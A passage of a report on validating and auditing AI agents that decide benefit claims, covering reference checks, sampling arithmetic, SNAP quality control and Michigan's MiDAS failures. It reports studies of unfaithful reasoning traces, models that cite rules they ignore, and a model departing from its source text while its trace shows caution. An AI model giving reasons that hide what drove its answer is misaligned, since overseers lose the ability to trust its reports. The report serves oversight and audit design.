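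The agent can still choose the wrong provision, misstate the text in its conclusion, or fail to request something it needs. On Monday it might have retrieved regulations 4 and 5 correctly but never requested regulation 6, on certificates. The log would show two requests, and an official with a list of the provisions relevant to the work condition could see in seconds that regulation 6 was missing. De Martim specifies the interface but reports no test of it, so the paper doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

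An office with encoded rules can go further and stop the agent from applying the law at all. In *From Vibes to Verification*, Gorissen describes a product from his company, Legalese, that lets an agent send facts to encoded rules and receive an answer with a trace of the conditions met. The agent then only gathers facts, and the official's job becomes much like approving a deterministic output. Gorissen gives no accuracy figures.

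### A borderline case: the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties can check that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs the award.

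The arbitrator examines the reasoning as well as the result, so she does more than approve a conclusion. Whether this counts as validation depends on what she compares the reasoning with. She has the contract, the parties' documents and her own knowledge of construction law. The association trained the system on past construction awards, which shapes the draft but does not give her a reference to compare it with line by line. Another arbitrator could read the same draft with different points in mind and find different faults.

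The summary of claims that the parties have checked is the closest thing to a reference. It stays fixed for that dispute, and the reviewer can use it as a checklist to confirm that the draft answers every claim and defence. This validates only the draft's completeness. She still has to judge whether each answer follows from the contract, and on that point she is approving the draft after reading its reasons rather than validating it. She could validate more of the reasoning by writing down what each claim requires before she opens the draft, then looking for each item in it. For a late payment claim, her list might include the due date, any notice the contract requires and any extension the parties agreed.

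## Errors that validation against a reference misses

An agent's refusal can match its reference on every line and still be wrong. Validation shows that the written reasoning agrees with the facts on file and the office's version of the rules, either of which may be mistaken. Suppose the last claimant had no certificate. She worked 40 hours in March, has a four-year-old, and shares her home with a sister who is there all day. A and D are false, B and C are true, and the refusal is correct. Small changes to this case produce wrong determinations that pass validation and right ones that fail it.

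### Wrong facts on both sides

Suppose the sister moved out in February, but the claim form dates from January and lists her as living with the claimant. The agent reads the form and writes that she can provide the care. The checking software takes C from the same form, so it marks the line as matching. But the claimant was the only adult at home in March and should have been exempt.

The official can catch this error by comparing the dates. The evidence is from January and the claim is for March, so nothing on file shows who lived there in March. The official can also check where each value came from. If the agent and the reference both rely on the same form, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the form itself.

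The same outdated fact can block a correct determination. Suppose the claimant writes in March that her sister has left. An agent that reads the letter will find the claimant exempt, but software that still relies on the January form will mark that conclusion as a contradiction. When a contradiction concerns a fact, the official should compare the two documents before she corrects the agent.

The problem is harder to see when the agent fills in the record itself. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must not set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Because the agent writes that field, checking it shows only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented. A benefit office would have the same problem with a box marked "household confirmed" that the agent ticks. Rhodes would let checks read only fields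 that the agent can't write, which here might include the phone system's log of a call to the claimant.

Stricter requirements for evidence prevent some errors but not all. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a rule-based program that allows an AI agent's proposed action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. The program accepts evidence only if it is of the required type and passes checks on its source, age, signature and consistency. With this step removed, the program wrongly allowed 29% of the synthetic test cases, compared with none when it was in place. But the design relies on the official sources of evidence being sound. A current, signed extract from an address register would pass even if the sister had never reported her move.

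### A wrong or outdated reference

The VeriWeave team also tested its reference labels. It had written 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, a third of them about public administration, and labelled each one "allow", "review" or "deny". Two annotators then labelled all 150 independently, without seeing the developers' labels or any system's output. They agreed with each other on every scenario and with the developers on 120. The developers had labelled the other 30 "review", while both annotators labelled them "allow".

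None of those 30 labels would have let through something unlawful, but they were a bigger problem than 80% agreement suggests. Of the 50 cases the developers had sent to review, 30 didn't need it. In a benefit office, 30 claimants would be waiting for a correct payment while an official confirmed it.

The program's decisions had the same fault. They included 30 needless reviews and no other errors, so the program would probably have scored perfectly in a test against the developers' labels alone. It was right about 99% of the time on 60,000 synthetic cases, whose answers were based on the same assumptions as the program.

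Mohsenzadegan and colleagues deliberately made their policy conservative, so the result isn't evidence that references usually err towards caution. The annotators' perfect agreement also suggests that the scenarios were clearer than the difficult claims an office handles.

A reference can go out of date even if nobody amends the law. De Martim points out that a binding judgment can change what a provision means without changing its wording. Suppose a court rules in February that an adult who works nights cannot "provide the care" during the day, but the office's encoded rule still counts every adult at the address. Checking the citation reveals no error because the regulation's text is the same. An agent that overlooks the judgment passes validation, while one that finds it and exempts the claimant fails. The official should be suspicious if the agent cites a judgment more recent than the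 last legal review of the reference, or if many contradictions concern the same rule.

Sometimes the lawyers got the answer right but the software stored it wrongly. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case from automated contract review. A program that loaded human reviewers' decisions entered "no violation" whenever a record lacked a particular piece of text. It therefore recorded an agreement without compulsory tax clauses as compliant in the reference. When the agent correctly reported the omission, the checker marked its answer as wrong. In some of these records the reviewer's own comment described a violation, so comparing the comment with the label would have revealed the mistake.

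### Terms with more than one defensible reading

Another version of the case replaces the sister with the child's grandmother, who is 79 and walks with a frame. She can watch the boy, make his lunch and phone for help, but she can't lift him or run after him. One official might decide that she "can provide the care" because he is calm and the work condition is only about 18 hours a week. Another might decide that nobody should leave a four-year-old with an adult who can't catch him. Unless a statute, judgment or binding guidance settles the point, neither official has made an interpretation error, but validation against a reference with one fixed answer will count one of them as wrong.

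Experiments that compare language models with judges have the same problem. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated a study in which 61 US federal judges had decided an invented car accident case. The judges had to choose between Nebraska law, which would give the injured passenger $750,000 for pain and similar losses, and Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000. Some had to follow Wyoming's firm rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to follow South Dakota's looser standard, which favours the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The study's designers took this to be the state where both people lived.

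The judges gave the designers' answer 52% of the time, and the older GPT-4.1 gave it 50% of the time. GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also gave it every time.

If every departure is an error, the judges were wrong almost half the time. By that measure, they were right 77% of the time under the rule but 45% under the standard, if each version of the case counts equally. Both figures are rough because the 61 judges were spread over eight versions. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas law, although both people had lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. Under the standard, judges must weigh several such connections, so the decision is defensible. A validator whose reference was "apply the law of the shared home state" would have marked it as contradicting the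 reference.

Other judges may have made plain mistakes, such as misreading where the passenger lived. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, while the designers' answers called for it in 46%, so some may have avoided it because they thought it unjust. Legal realists, who hold that judges look past formal rules to consequences, might defend even deliberate avoidance of the cap.

A benefit official has far less freedom than this. If the regulation requires 80 hours and gives no power to waive the condition, accepting 78 is an error, even if done out of kindness. But when a decision departs from the reference on "can provide the care", the official should read the reasons before deciding whether anything went wrong. GPT-5's perfect score under the South Dakota standard shows that it applied the usual reading consistently. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise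 a case in which the usual reading fits badly.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and ranks sound legal reasoning above agreement with the court's outcome. It notes that a mismatch with that outcome can come from real ambiguity or missing context.

Validation can also reject sound reasoning because of its wording. In one of Wahi's cases, an agent and a human reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor didn't control the target, and the reviewer's was that the parties had used the wrong type of contract. A language model that compared the two explanations failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. When the result is right but the explanation fails validation, an official should check whether the agent has found another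 good reason.

An office can test whether a term is open by giving the same file to two officials who don't confer. If they disagree and nothing in the law settles the matter, the reference should leave the question to a person. Running the agent several times takes less effort, and inconsistent answers are a good reason to call in an official. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose work Posner and Saran cite, found that some older models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question in up to half of cases.

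Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly is weak evidence that the question is settled. Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times, and its answers were about as stable for conditions that need judgement as for those that a fixed check could settle. Only 20 conditions reached this test, but a plausible explanation is that the model made the same judgement each time.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

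Suppose the agent refuses the claim because, according to a neighbour's letter, the grandmother "watches him most afternoons". The letter is in the file, the quotation is accurate, and an official could reasonably agree. Yet the agent might have granted the claim if the claimant had written in a different dialect, and the official could not learn this from the agent's reasoning trace.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of race, gender and age in people's writing changed models' answers in five fields, including law and government benefits. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that gender, race and, in hiring, the ability to speak Spanish influenced models' decisions on job, loan and university applications but went unmentioned in their reasoning. The effects were about 3–5%, smaller than the 6–12% that earlier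 researchers found on the same hiring data. This fits with evidence that writing out the reasoning reduces bias. A reviewer could not detect an effect of this size in a single case, but it could still change many results in a large caseload.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model adopts the suggested answer and whether its trace mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size.

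These figures don't transfer directly to a benefit office. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so a model has no single faithfulness score. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task well. An official may therefore have more reason to trust the trace of a long earnings calculation than a two-line opinion on whether a grandmother is fit to look after a child.

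The most direct legal evidence comes from *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026). The researchers asked seven models to decide cases and name the legal authority they relied on, then swapped that authority for an unrelated one and kept the facts the same. In one set, the question changed from whether a state had violated the right to private life to whether it had violated the ban on torture. The models named the right authority in 67–100% of answers. After the swap, their verdicts changed in 30–77% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43–50% of contract cases.

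An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, because the facts may violate neither provision or both. The researchers looked separately at the contract cases in which the correct answers differed, where the verdict should always have changed but did so only 50–67% of the time. Each model had only 12 such cases, and some of the failures may be due to poor legal ability rather than to the clause having no effect on the verdict. The models were also fairly small (8 to 70 billion parameters). Even so, an official should treat a correct citation as a sign that the agent identified the relevant rule, but as weak evidence that the rule affected the result.

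A trace can also contain good reasons for doing the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models had to stick to a source text. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed without comment. Someone who read only Claude's trace would see responsible caution, so the official needs to see the agent's original instructions next to its reasoning.

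Offices can test for this themselves. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which the tester changes the factor given as decisive in the trace and runs the case again. If the reason given for a refusal was the neighbour's letter, the tester removes the letter. If the agent still refuses, now because the grandmother is "at home every day", it probably wasn't relying on the letter. For *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, lawyers similarly edited one fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should reverse. The tester should also change details that shouldn't affect the outcome, such as the claimant's name or writing style.

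Developers' own reports are a poor substitute. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures.

An unfaithful trace can still contain a sound argument. If the payslips show 40 hours, the claimant has no young child and no certificate, and the regulation offers no other exemption, the refusal is correct whatever led the agent to it. Unfaithfulness matters more for predicting the agent's next determination. An official who reads a good argument about certificates can't assume that the agent will take a certificate into account next time.

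### Conditions that only look checkable

Validation sends claims that the reference doesn't cover to a person, which works only if someone can tell which claims those are. Suppose the reference has a yes-or-no field called "other_adult_can_provide_care". The agent enters "yes" for the grandmother, the software finds "yes" in the reference, and the line passes. Nobody has judged whether she is fit to provide care, because the field's name makes a judgement look like a recorded fact.

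Rhodes tested whether language models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure can settle and which need judgement. He asked four models to classify 832 conditions from six collections of rules and tasks. For instance, if a firm must disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days, software can count the days, but someone has to judge which conflicts are material.

The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US brokerage guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classified 145. GPT-4o wrongly classified 74% of the checkable conditions as needing judgement. In an office, this would mean paying officials to do routine checks such as comparing dates.

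On 73 rules from a working credit agent, all the models leaned the other way, towards calling rules checkable. Of the 24 rules that needed judgement, GPT-4o called 71% checkable, while Claude Opus, the most careful of the four models, called 29% checkable. Requiring all four to agree didn't solve the problem, because seven of the 41 rules they all called checkable needed judgement. A newer reasoning model, added later, did worse than any of the four, calling 92% of the rules that needed judgement checkable.

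The exact rates are uncertain because the credit rules came from a single agent and 20 of the 24 judgement rules combined a checkable part with one that needed judgement. The direction of the error is still worrying, because no person reviews a condition that a model wrongly classifies as checkable.

Rhodes proposes ignoring the models' opinions and testing the check itself instead. The check must read only fields that the agent can't write, respond when those fields change, and give the same result when someone rewords the record. This test admitted 20 of the 73 rules, three of them wrongly. The test also doesn't show whether a check covers the whole rule. In one case, the rule had three requirements and the check covered only one.

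Rhodes is concerned with firms that face thousands of rules, where nobody could sort every condition by hand. An office that runs one benefit probably has a few dozen conditions, and a lawyer can mark each as checkable or not before the agent handles any claims. An official can later search for words such as "adequate", "suitable" or "can" in the lines marked as matching. If a line with such a word passed without a person's involvement, the reference has probably treated a judgement as a fact.

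### Whether good written reasons are enough

One could argue that none of this matters if the written reasons justify the result. A court reviewing an official's refusal normally reads the reasons and the evidence and does not try to reconstruct what the official was thinking. If the reasons establish every element, the claimant is not entitled to the payment, regardless of why the official wrote them. On this view, it would be odd to demand more of an agent.

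The argument is right when the rules are closed, the facts are verified and the reference lists every ground of exemption. An office that has confirmed the hours, the household and the lack of a certificate has little to gain by investigating what caused the agent to refuse that claim.

The argument is much weaker when a term is open, because there may be good reasons for either result. The grandmother's file might contain both the neighbour's letter and a doctor's note about two falls last winter. An agent can cite the letter, leave out the note and produce a refusal in which every line matches. The official can look for documents about the grandmother's health that are missing from the trace. She can also ask the agent to argue for the opposite result from the same file, and if that argument is just as good, the original reasons did not settle the claim.

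Agents are good at producing reasons for a conclusion they are given. Early in the work on *JPO*, the researchers showed a model the outcomes of criminal judgments and had it write explanations, and it reasoned backwards from the outcomes.

The comparison with courts also supports the other side. *Judge AI*, an earlier experiment by Posner and Saran (2026), tested GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in a previous study. Where precedent supported the conviction, all the judges who saw an unrepentant defendant upheld it, but only 40% of those who saw a remorseful one did. The groups were small, and remorse might arguably have some bearing on intent. But none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a reader could not have told from them that it mattered. GPT-4o showed no significant effect of sympathy. Reviewing stated reasons misses hidden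 influences in people too, but an office that accepts this weakness in an official's work may not want to repeat it across an entire caseload.

Inconsistency is the hardest problem for the argument, because it shows only when sets of reasons are compared. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which a model could answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each answer can come with a plausible explanation. Courts have a similar problem. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 US civil lawsuits that courts had assigned to judges at random, and found that facts from the judges' biographies helped predict the decisions, a pattern no single opinion would show.

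Suppose two claimants have equally frail mothers at home. The agent exempts one on the grounds that her mother can't lift the child, and refuses the other on the grounds that her mother can phone for help. Both traces could pass validation, and an official would notice the unequal treatment only if she saw both files together.

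## Auditing autonomous determinations after the fact

An auditor can compare those two files. She can draw on thousands of past determinations to compare similar cases and look for recurring faults.

Offices that set up an audit of an agent may have little existing practice to build on. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials and found that compliance units usually got involved when something new happened, such as the start of a project, and stopped once they had approved it. They also note that no audit framework for agents was well established at the time. An office therefore has to plan its audit before the agent's first determination, so that the records an auditor will need are kept from the start.

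### What to keep

| What to keep | For a refusal of the invented benefit | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | The payslips, claim form and certificate as they stood that day, with dates of receipt | Whether the facts were right and complete |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and settings, and the version of any encoded rules | Which other cases might share a fault |
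| Law in force | The regulations as they applied in March, and any judgment that interprets them | Whether the agent applied the right law |
| Tools called | Every search and database query, with the result it returned | What the agent looked at and what it missed |
| Reasoning trace | The full text, including abandoned steps | Where the written argument went wrong |
| Authority | The provision or delegation that let the system decide, and its limits | Whether the system had the power to decide this case |
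| Notice | The letter as sent, with its date and address | Whether the claimant could understand and contest the refusal |

The office should store copies instead of links. A link to the address register shows who lives with the claimant today, which may differ from what the agent saw in March.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that companies supplying agents begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An auditor can use this inventory to identify where records should exist. The records will still have gaps because, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, many public bodies run partly manual processes on old systems. If a clerk confirmed the claimant's household by phone, the file should at least show that the call took place and who made it.

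### When a log can settle a legal question

Suppose a log shows that the agent opened document 14 at 10:02 and refused the claim at 10:05. The auditor wants to know whether the agent took the certificate of unfitness into account. She can't tell, because the log doesn't record that document 14 is a certificate or how it relates to the agent's finding that there was no certificate.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can settle a question like this only if it labels events in legal terms, which Janssen calls typing, and records the relation on which the answer depends. Here the label would identify document 14 as a certificate of unfitness that covers March, and the relation would link the agent's finding on the certificate to that document. The auditor would need both, because the label alone would show that the agent opened a certificate but not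 whether it used it, and the relation alone would show that the finding came from document 14 but not what the document was.

Janssen's main example is an information barrier inside a company. One agent is allowed to read a "deal room" that holds confidential information about a transaction, and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A breach occurs only if something the first agent read ends up in a message from the second. A log of only actions and permissions would show two lawful events. To show whether a breach occurred, the log must also mark the deal room and the trading desk as opposite sides of the barrier and trace the content of the message back to its source.

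The same reasoning applies to whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether delegated authority was still valid when an agent used it, and whether a person could have intervened. To judge whether a person could have intervened, the auditor needs to know who had the power to override at that moment and how long they had to use it, so a log entry such as "human override enabled" is not enough.

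A log with both features can still be false or incomplete. It will also miss information that is passed on in a summary without its source, or that a person reads on one screen and types into another. Janssen limits the criterion to yes-or-no findings about specific events and excludes fairness, so a log that met the criterion wouldn't by itself show that the agent had treated two similar claimants differently.

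The argument is close to a truism, since nobody can find an answer in a log that doesn't contain it. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the logs now in use already had both features. To test it, he has designed an experiment in which three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel would get a plain action log, the second a log with links showing what came from what, and the third a log with both the links and the legal labels. The criterion would fail if the first panel did as well as the third. As of July 2026, he had not yet recruited any participants. Experienced auditors may be able to work out more from context than he expects.

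An office can run a small version of this test itself by writing down five questions a claimant's lawyer might ask, giving an auditor the log of a closed case, and seeing which questions she can answer.

### Why running the agent again proves little

An auditor can reproduce a deterministic system's output from the stored inputs and rules, but an agent may produce a different output when she reruns it. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs can diverge after a sentence. The supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model since the original decision, as suppliers did during the tests on citizenship and spacecraft rules in spring 2026. The agent's searches may also return newer documents.

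The auditor can remove some of these differences by giving the agent the stored results of its original searches. Suppose she then runs the case 20 times and gets 13 refusals and 7 exemptions. She has learned that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a serious finding, but she still doesn't know why the agent originally refused the claim. Even 20 refusals wouldn't show that the original refusal was correct.

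Reruns are more useful for detecting change. An office can rerun a fixed set of closed cases every month. If the results shift although nobody at the office has changed anything, the auditor knows to look more closely at real determinations from that month onward.

### Choosing which cases to examine

The auditor needs a complete list of claims before drawing a sample. The list should include claims that the system closed as incomplete or that claimants withdrew, because a wrongful refusal can look like either.

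In a random sample, every determination has the same chance of selection. This is the only simple way to estimate how often the system is wrong, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an office issues 20,000 determinations, and an auditor examines 300 at random and finds no errors. If p is the share of all determinations that are wrong, the chance that every case in the sample is right is

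**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

With p at 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 200 of the 20,000 determinations were wrong, an auditor would still get a clean sample about one time in twenty. By the usual convention, a clean sample lets her rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases in the clean sample.

Rare faults are even easier to miss. Suppose one clinic's certificates never reach the file, and this causes 40 wrongful refusals. Each of the 40 has a 300 in 20,000 chance of selection, or 1.5%, and so a 98.5% chance of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is

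**0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55**

The auditor would therefore find none of the 40 affected cases about 55% of the time. About 33% of the time she would find exactly one, which would look like an isolated mistake. She would find two or more, enough to suggest a pattern, only about 12% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would need to examine more than 1,400 cases.

Stratifying can improve these odds. The auditor divides the determinations into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 are refusals of people who mentioned an illness on the claim form, and all 40 victims of the scanning fault are among them. If she takes 100 of her 300 cases from this group, each victim has a 10% chance of selection, and the chance of missing all 40 falls from 55% to less than 2%.

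The gain comes from examining more cases in the group with the fault. If she had sampled that group in proportion to its size, she would have drawn only 15 cases from it, and the chance of missing the fault would still be about 55%. However, the larger sample from that group leaves only 200 cases for the other 19,000 determinations. If she finds no errors in those 200, the error rate among the 19,000 could still be as high as about 1.5%, instead of 1%.

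She also has to weight the results. Each case from the small group stands for 10 determinations, and each of the others stands for 95. If she finds four errors in the small group and one in the rest, her estimate is 4 × 10 + 1 × 95 = 135 wrong determinations, or about 0.7%. Dividing five errors by 300 cases would greatly overstate the error rate, at 1.7%.

Choosing the strata is hard because auditors must do it before they know where the fault is. Refusals should normally be separate from grants because a wrong refusal and a wrong grant cause different harms. It is also sensible to divide cases by the ground of refusal, the version of the model or rules, and how the evidence arrived.

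Risk-based selection picks the cases that seem most likely to be wrong. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) describes patterns from audits of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, that can help identify these cases. Households at or near the maximum benefit have more errors large enough to count. A high ratio of housing costs to income also helps predict errors, because it can point to unreported income. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Nevada uses commercial software to score its whole SNAP caseload in this way, and the supplier reports that caseworkers found $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months.

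An auditor who selects files by risk will usually find more errors per file than with a random sample, but she can't use the result to estimate the overall error rate. If the risk score is based on past audits, she will also tend to find the kinds of error that past auditors found. If they examined only people who received payments, the score won't help her find wrongful refusals. An office that selects by risk should therefore keep part of the sample random, as German tax law requires for automated assessments.

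### Deciding the case afresh

The auditor should decide each sampled case herself before she sees the system's result, because the result could anchor her judgment, as it can an approver's. Knowing the result also affects how carefully she checks her own decision. If she disagrees with the system, she may go back to the file to make sure, but if she agrees, she moves on to the next case and misses any mistake they both made.

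The auditor can decide the case herself from a file that leaves out the agent's determination, the trace and the letter, as the second official does in a blind test of approvers. If she and the agent reach different answers, whoever settles the case shouldn't know which answer was the agent's. She reads the trace last, to find where the agent went wrong.

The auditor should also ring the claimant, since the file won't show a certificate that was sent but never arrived. If something changed after the determination, she should assess separately whether the determination was correct when it was made and whether the payment is correct now. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* explains that in SNAP, a household can count as an error because its circumstances changed after a caseworker had decided correctly. Counting such cases is reasonable for measuring money wrongly paid, but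 misleading for judging the decision-maker.

Auditors miss errors too, which the arithmetic above ignored. If they catch only 60% of the errors in the cases they examine, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.7% even when they find none in a sample of 300. Planting known errors among the cases can show what share auditors actually catch.

### SNAP quality control, a working audit

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs one of the largest audits of benefit determinations. States decide who qualifies for SNAP and how much they receive, and the federal government has so far paid for the benefits. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, state reviewers examine about 50,000 cases a year, interviewing each household and checking its circumstances against several sources. Federal reviewers then re-examine about half of these cases, and USDA uses any differences to adjust the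 state's error rate. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, put the share of cases re-examined at about a third.

Each review takes longer than the original decision did. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year. In fiscal 2023 reviewers examined 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, which puts the cost at roughly $2,200 a case.

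The result is a payment error rate, which measures dollars rather than decisions. Overpayments and underpayments add up instead of cancelling out. In an example from FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, a state pays out $10 million, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 too much to eligible ones, and underpays other households by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%. Reviewers ignore differences of $58 or less for eligible households.

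The national error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). This doesn't mean one household in ten received the wrong amount. USDA stresses that most errors are unintentional. Some errors involve no wrong payment. FRAC describes a case that counted as an error because a landlord's form lacked a phone number, although the household received the right amount.

From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. The share is 5% for rates from 6% to 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to 10%, and 15% above that. Missouri, at 8.7%, could owe about $150 million a year, according to ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026).

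The samples are too small for such fine distinctions. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval is more than four points wide, while the middle bands are two points wide. Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that nobody can reliably tell a state at 8.5% from one at 7.1%, but the first would owe twice as much. An older penalty, which still applies, allows for this by using the lower end of the confidence interval, but the new cost share uses the central estimate.

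### What the penalties reward

Tying money to an agency's error rate changes how the agency behaves, and the formula determines the direction of the change. Corinth (2026) works out the incentives in *Paying for Payment Errors*. For example, suppose a state has paid out $10,000 so far with $1,000 in errors, a rate of 10%, and the next household is entitled to $300.

| What the state does | Error that counts | New rate |
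|---|---|---|
| Pays the correct $300 | $0 | 9.71% |
| Pays $350 | $0, because the difference is under $58 | 9.66% |
| Pays $400 | $100 | 10.58% |
| Pays $200 | $100 | 10.78% |
| Wrongly refuses the household | $0 | 10.00% |

A small overpayment lowers the rate more than the correct payment does, because it increases the total paid without counting as an error. An underpayment raises the rate more than an overpayment of the same size does. A wrongful refusal doesn't count as an error, but it doesn't help this state, because paying the household correctly would have lowered the rate.

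That changes if the household's circumstances are hard to verify, for example because its members' working hours vary from week to week. Suppose states average $45 in counted errors on such cases. Paying the household would raise the error rate to about 10.1%, so the state would have a lower rate if it turned the household away. Corinth's general rule is that a household lowers the rate if its expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. People with irregular work or changing households are therefore at the greatest risk of being turned away.

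It is uncertain whether states have acted on this. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and some commentators blamed the new penalties. Corinth found no link between the strength of a state's incentive and the size of its fall, but comparing states could not detect an effect that was similar in all of them. Other parts of the same law tightened work requirements, which may also have contributed to the fall.

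Reviewers check refusals by drawing a separate sample of households whose claims the state denied, suspended or terminated, as described in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Annual Report*. The results go into a different error rate, which doesn't affect what the state owes.

The evidence that agencies distort their own audits is much stronger. In a September 2015 report on eight states, USDA's inspector general found that consultants had taught state reviewers to look for ways to remove any error they found. Reviewers would ask for extra payslips in the hope of changing the average income, or help the household find expenses it had never reported, but they did not give the same attention to cases that looked correct. In one case, a reviewer found an overpayment of $164 and used these methods to reduce it to $84.

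Seven of the eight states hired such consultants, and their reported error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before they did so to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. At the time, states with low error rates earned bonuses. The federal agency in charge of SNAP objected that the inspectors had ignored other explanations for the drops. The inspectors replied that most of the drops came right after the consultants arrived and that they had found no evidence for the alternatives. They also had reviewers' notes describing the methods, which are more persuasive evidence than the timing.

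Louisiana later paid to settle allegations that it had earned bonuses on biased figures. The Department of Justice called this the fifth settlement with a state agency over the matter. Seven of the eight states with the lowest SNAP error rates in fiscal 2014 had been clients of the same consultants, according to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*.

The inspectors recommended that the federal government or an independent body take over the reviews if the benefits justified the cost. A benefit office that audits its own agent has the same conflict of interest. At a minimum, auditors shouldn't report to the manager who runs the system, and the rules for rechecking a case should be the same whether or not the first check found an error. An office that rewards a low error rate should include wrongful refusals in that rate.

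### MiDAS and the cost of finding out late

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS made many of these determinations with no official involved. The state then took money from people's wages, tax refunds and bank accounts.

The best-known error rate is 93%. It comes from a state review of about 22,000 determinations that the computer had made alone, and it became public in December 2016 (Associated Press, 2017). Some sources give a rate of 92%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes that figure to the state auditor, but adds that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals, so the 92% seems to describe people who appealed. News reports, including Michigan Public's *Two people falsely accused of unemployment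 fraud can take case to Court* (2019), usually put the number of people or claims affected at about 40,000.

A simple audit could have found a fault of this size. If 93% of the findings were wrong from the start, an official who reopened five random cases in the first month would almost certainly have found at least three false accusations. The chance that all five findings would be right was less than two in a million.

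Instead, the system ran unattended for 22 months, and another 16 months passed before the error rate became public. People who had lost money sued in 2015, and in July 2022 the state's supreme court held that they could seek damages. The two sides settled that October, nine years after the system started, and the legislature set aside $20 million, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

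Delay also excluded some people from the lawsuit. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), the court limited the suit in 2019 to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. By that date the system had been issuing fraud accusations for more than 16 months.

### What appeals reveal and what they hide

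Appeals give an office evidence of error for the least effort, because claimants find the errors. They gave an accurate warning in Michigan, where only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, close to the share a later review found to be sound across the whole caseload.

An office can't count on such a match. Suppose one office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty claimants appeal, and 30 of them, all wrongly refused, win. A second office also refuses 1,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, but its letters are so unclear that only 20 claimants appeal. Twelve of them, all wrongly refused, win. Claimants win 60% of appeals at both offices, and the second office has fewer appeals. A manager who looked only at appeals would think the second office was doing better, although it makes four times as many errors.

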